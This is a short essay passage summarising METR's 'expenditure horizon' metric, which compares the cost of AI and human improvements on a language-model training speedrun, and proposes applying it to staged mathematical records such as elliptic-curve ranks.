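The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a measure from outside mathematics, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. METR tested this on a contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, and most of that time went into ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 a run, starting from an already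 highly optimised record. The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and only GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, of about 1% and 1.5%.

The method works because a training run can get 1% faster. Proofs usually don't allow such partial gains, since 99% of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be worth very little until someone found the rest. The method would better suit records that mathematicians improve in stages, such as the highest known rank of an elliptic curve or numerical bounds. Researchers could have several AI systems try to improve the same record on a range of budgets, count the failed runs, and compare the cost of each improvement with what people had spent on the previous one.

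An equivalent forecast for a single famous problem would give the chance of a proof at spending levels of $1,000, $1 million and $100 million. Nobody appears to have published one for any open Millennium problem.
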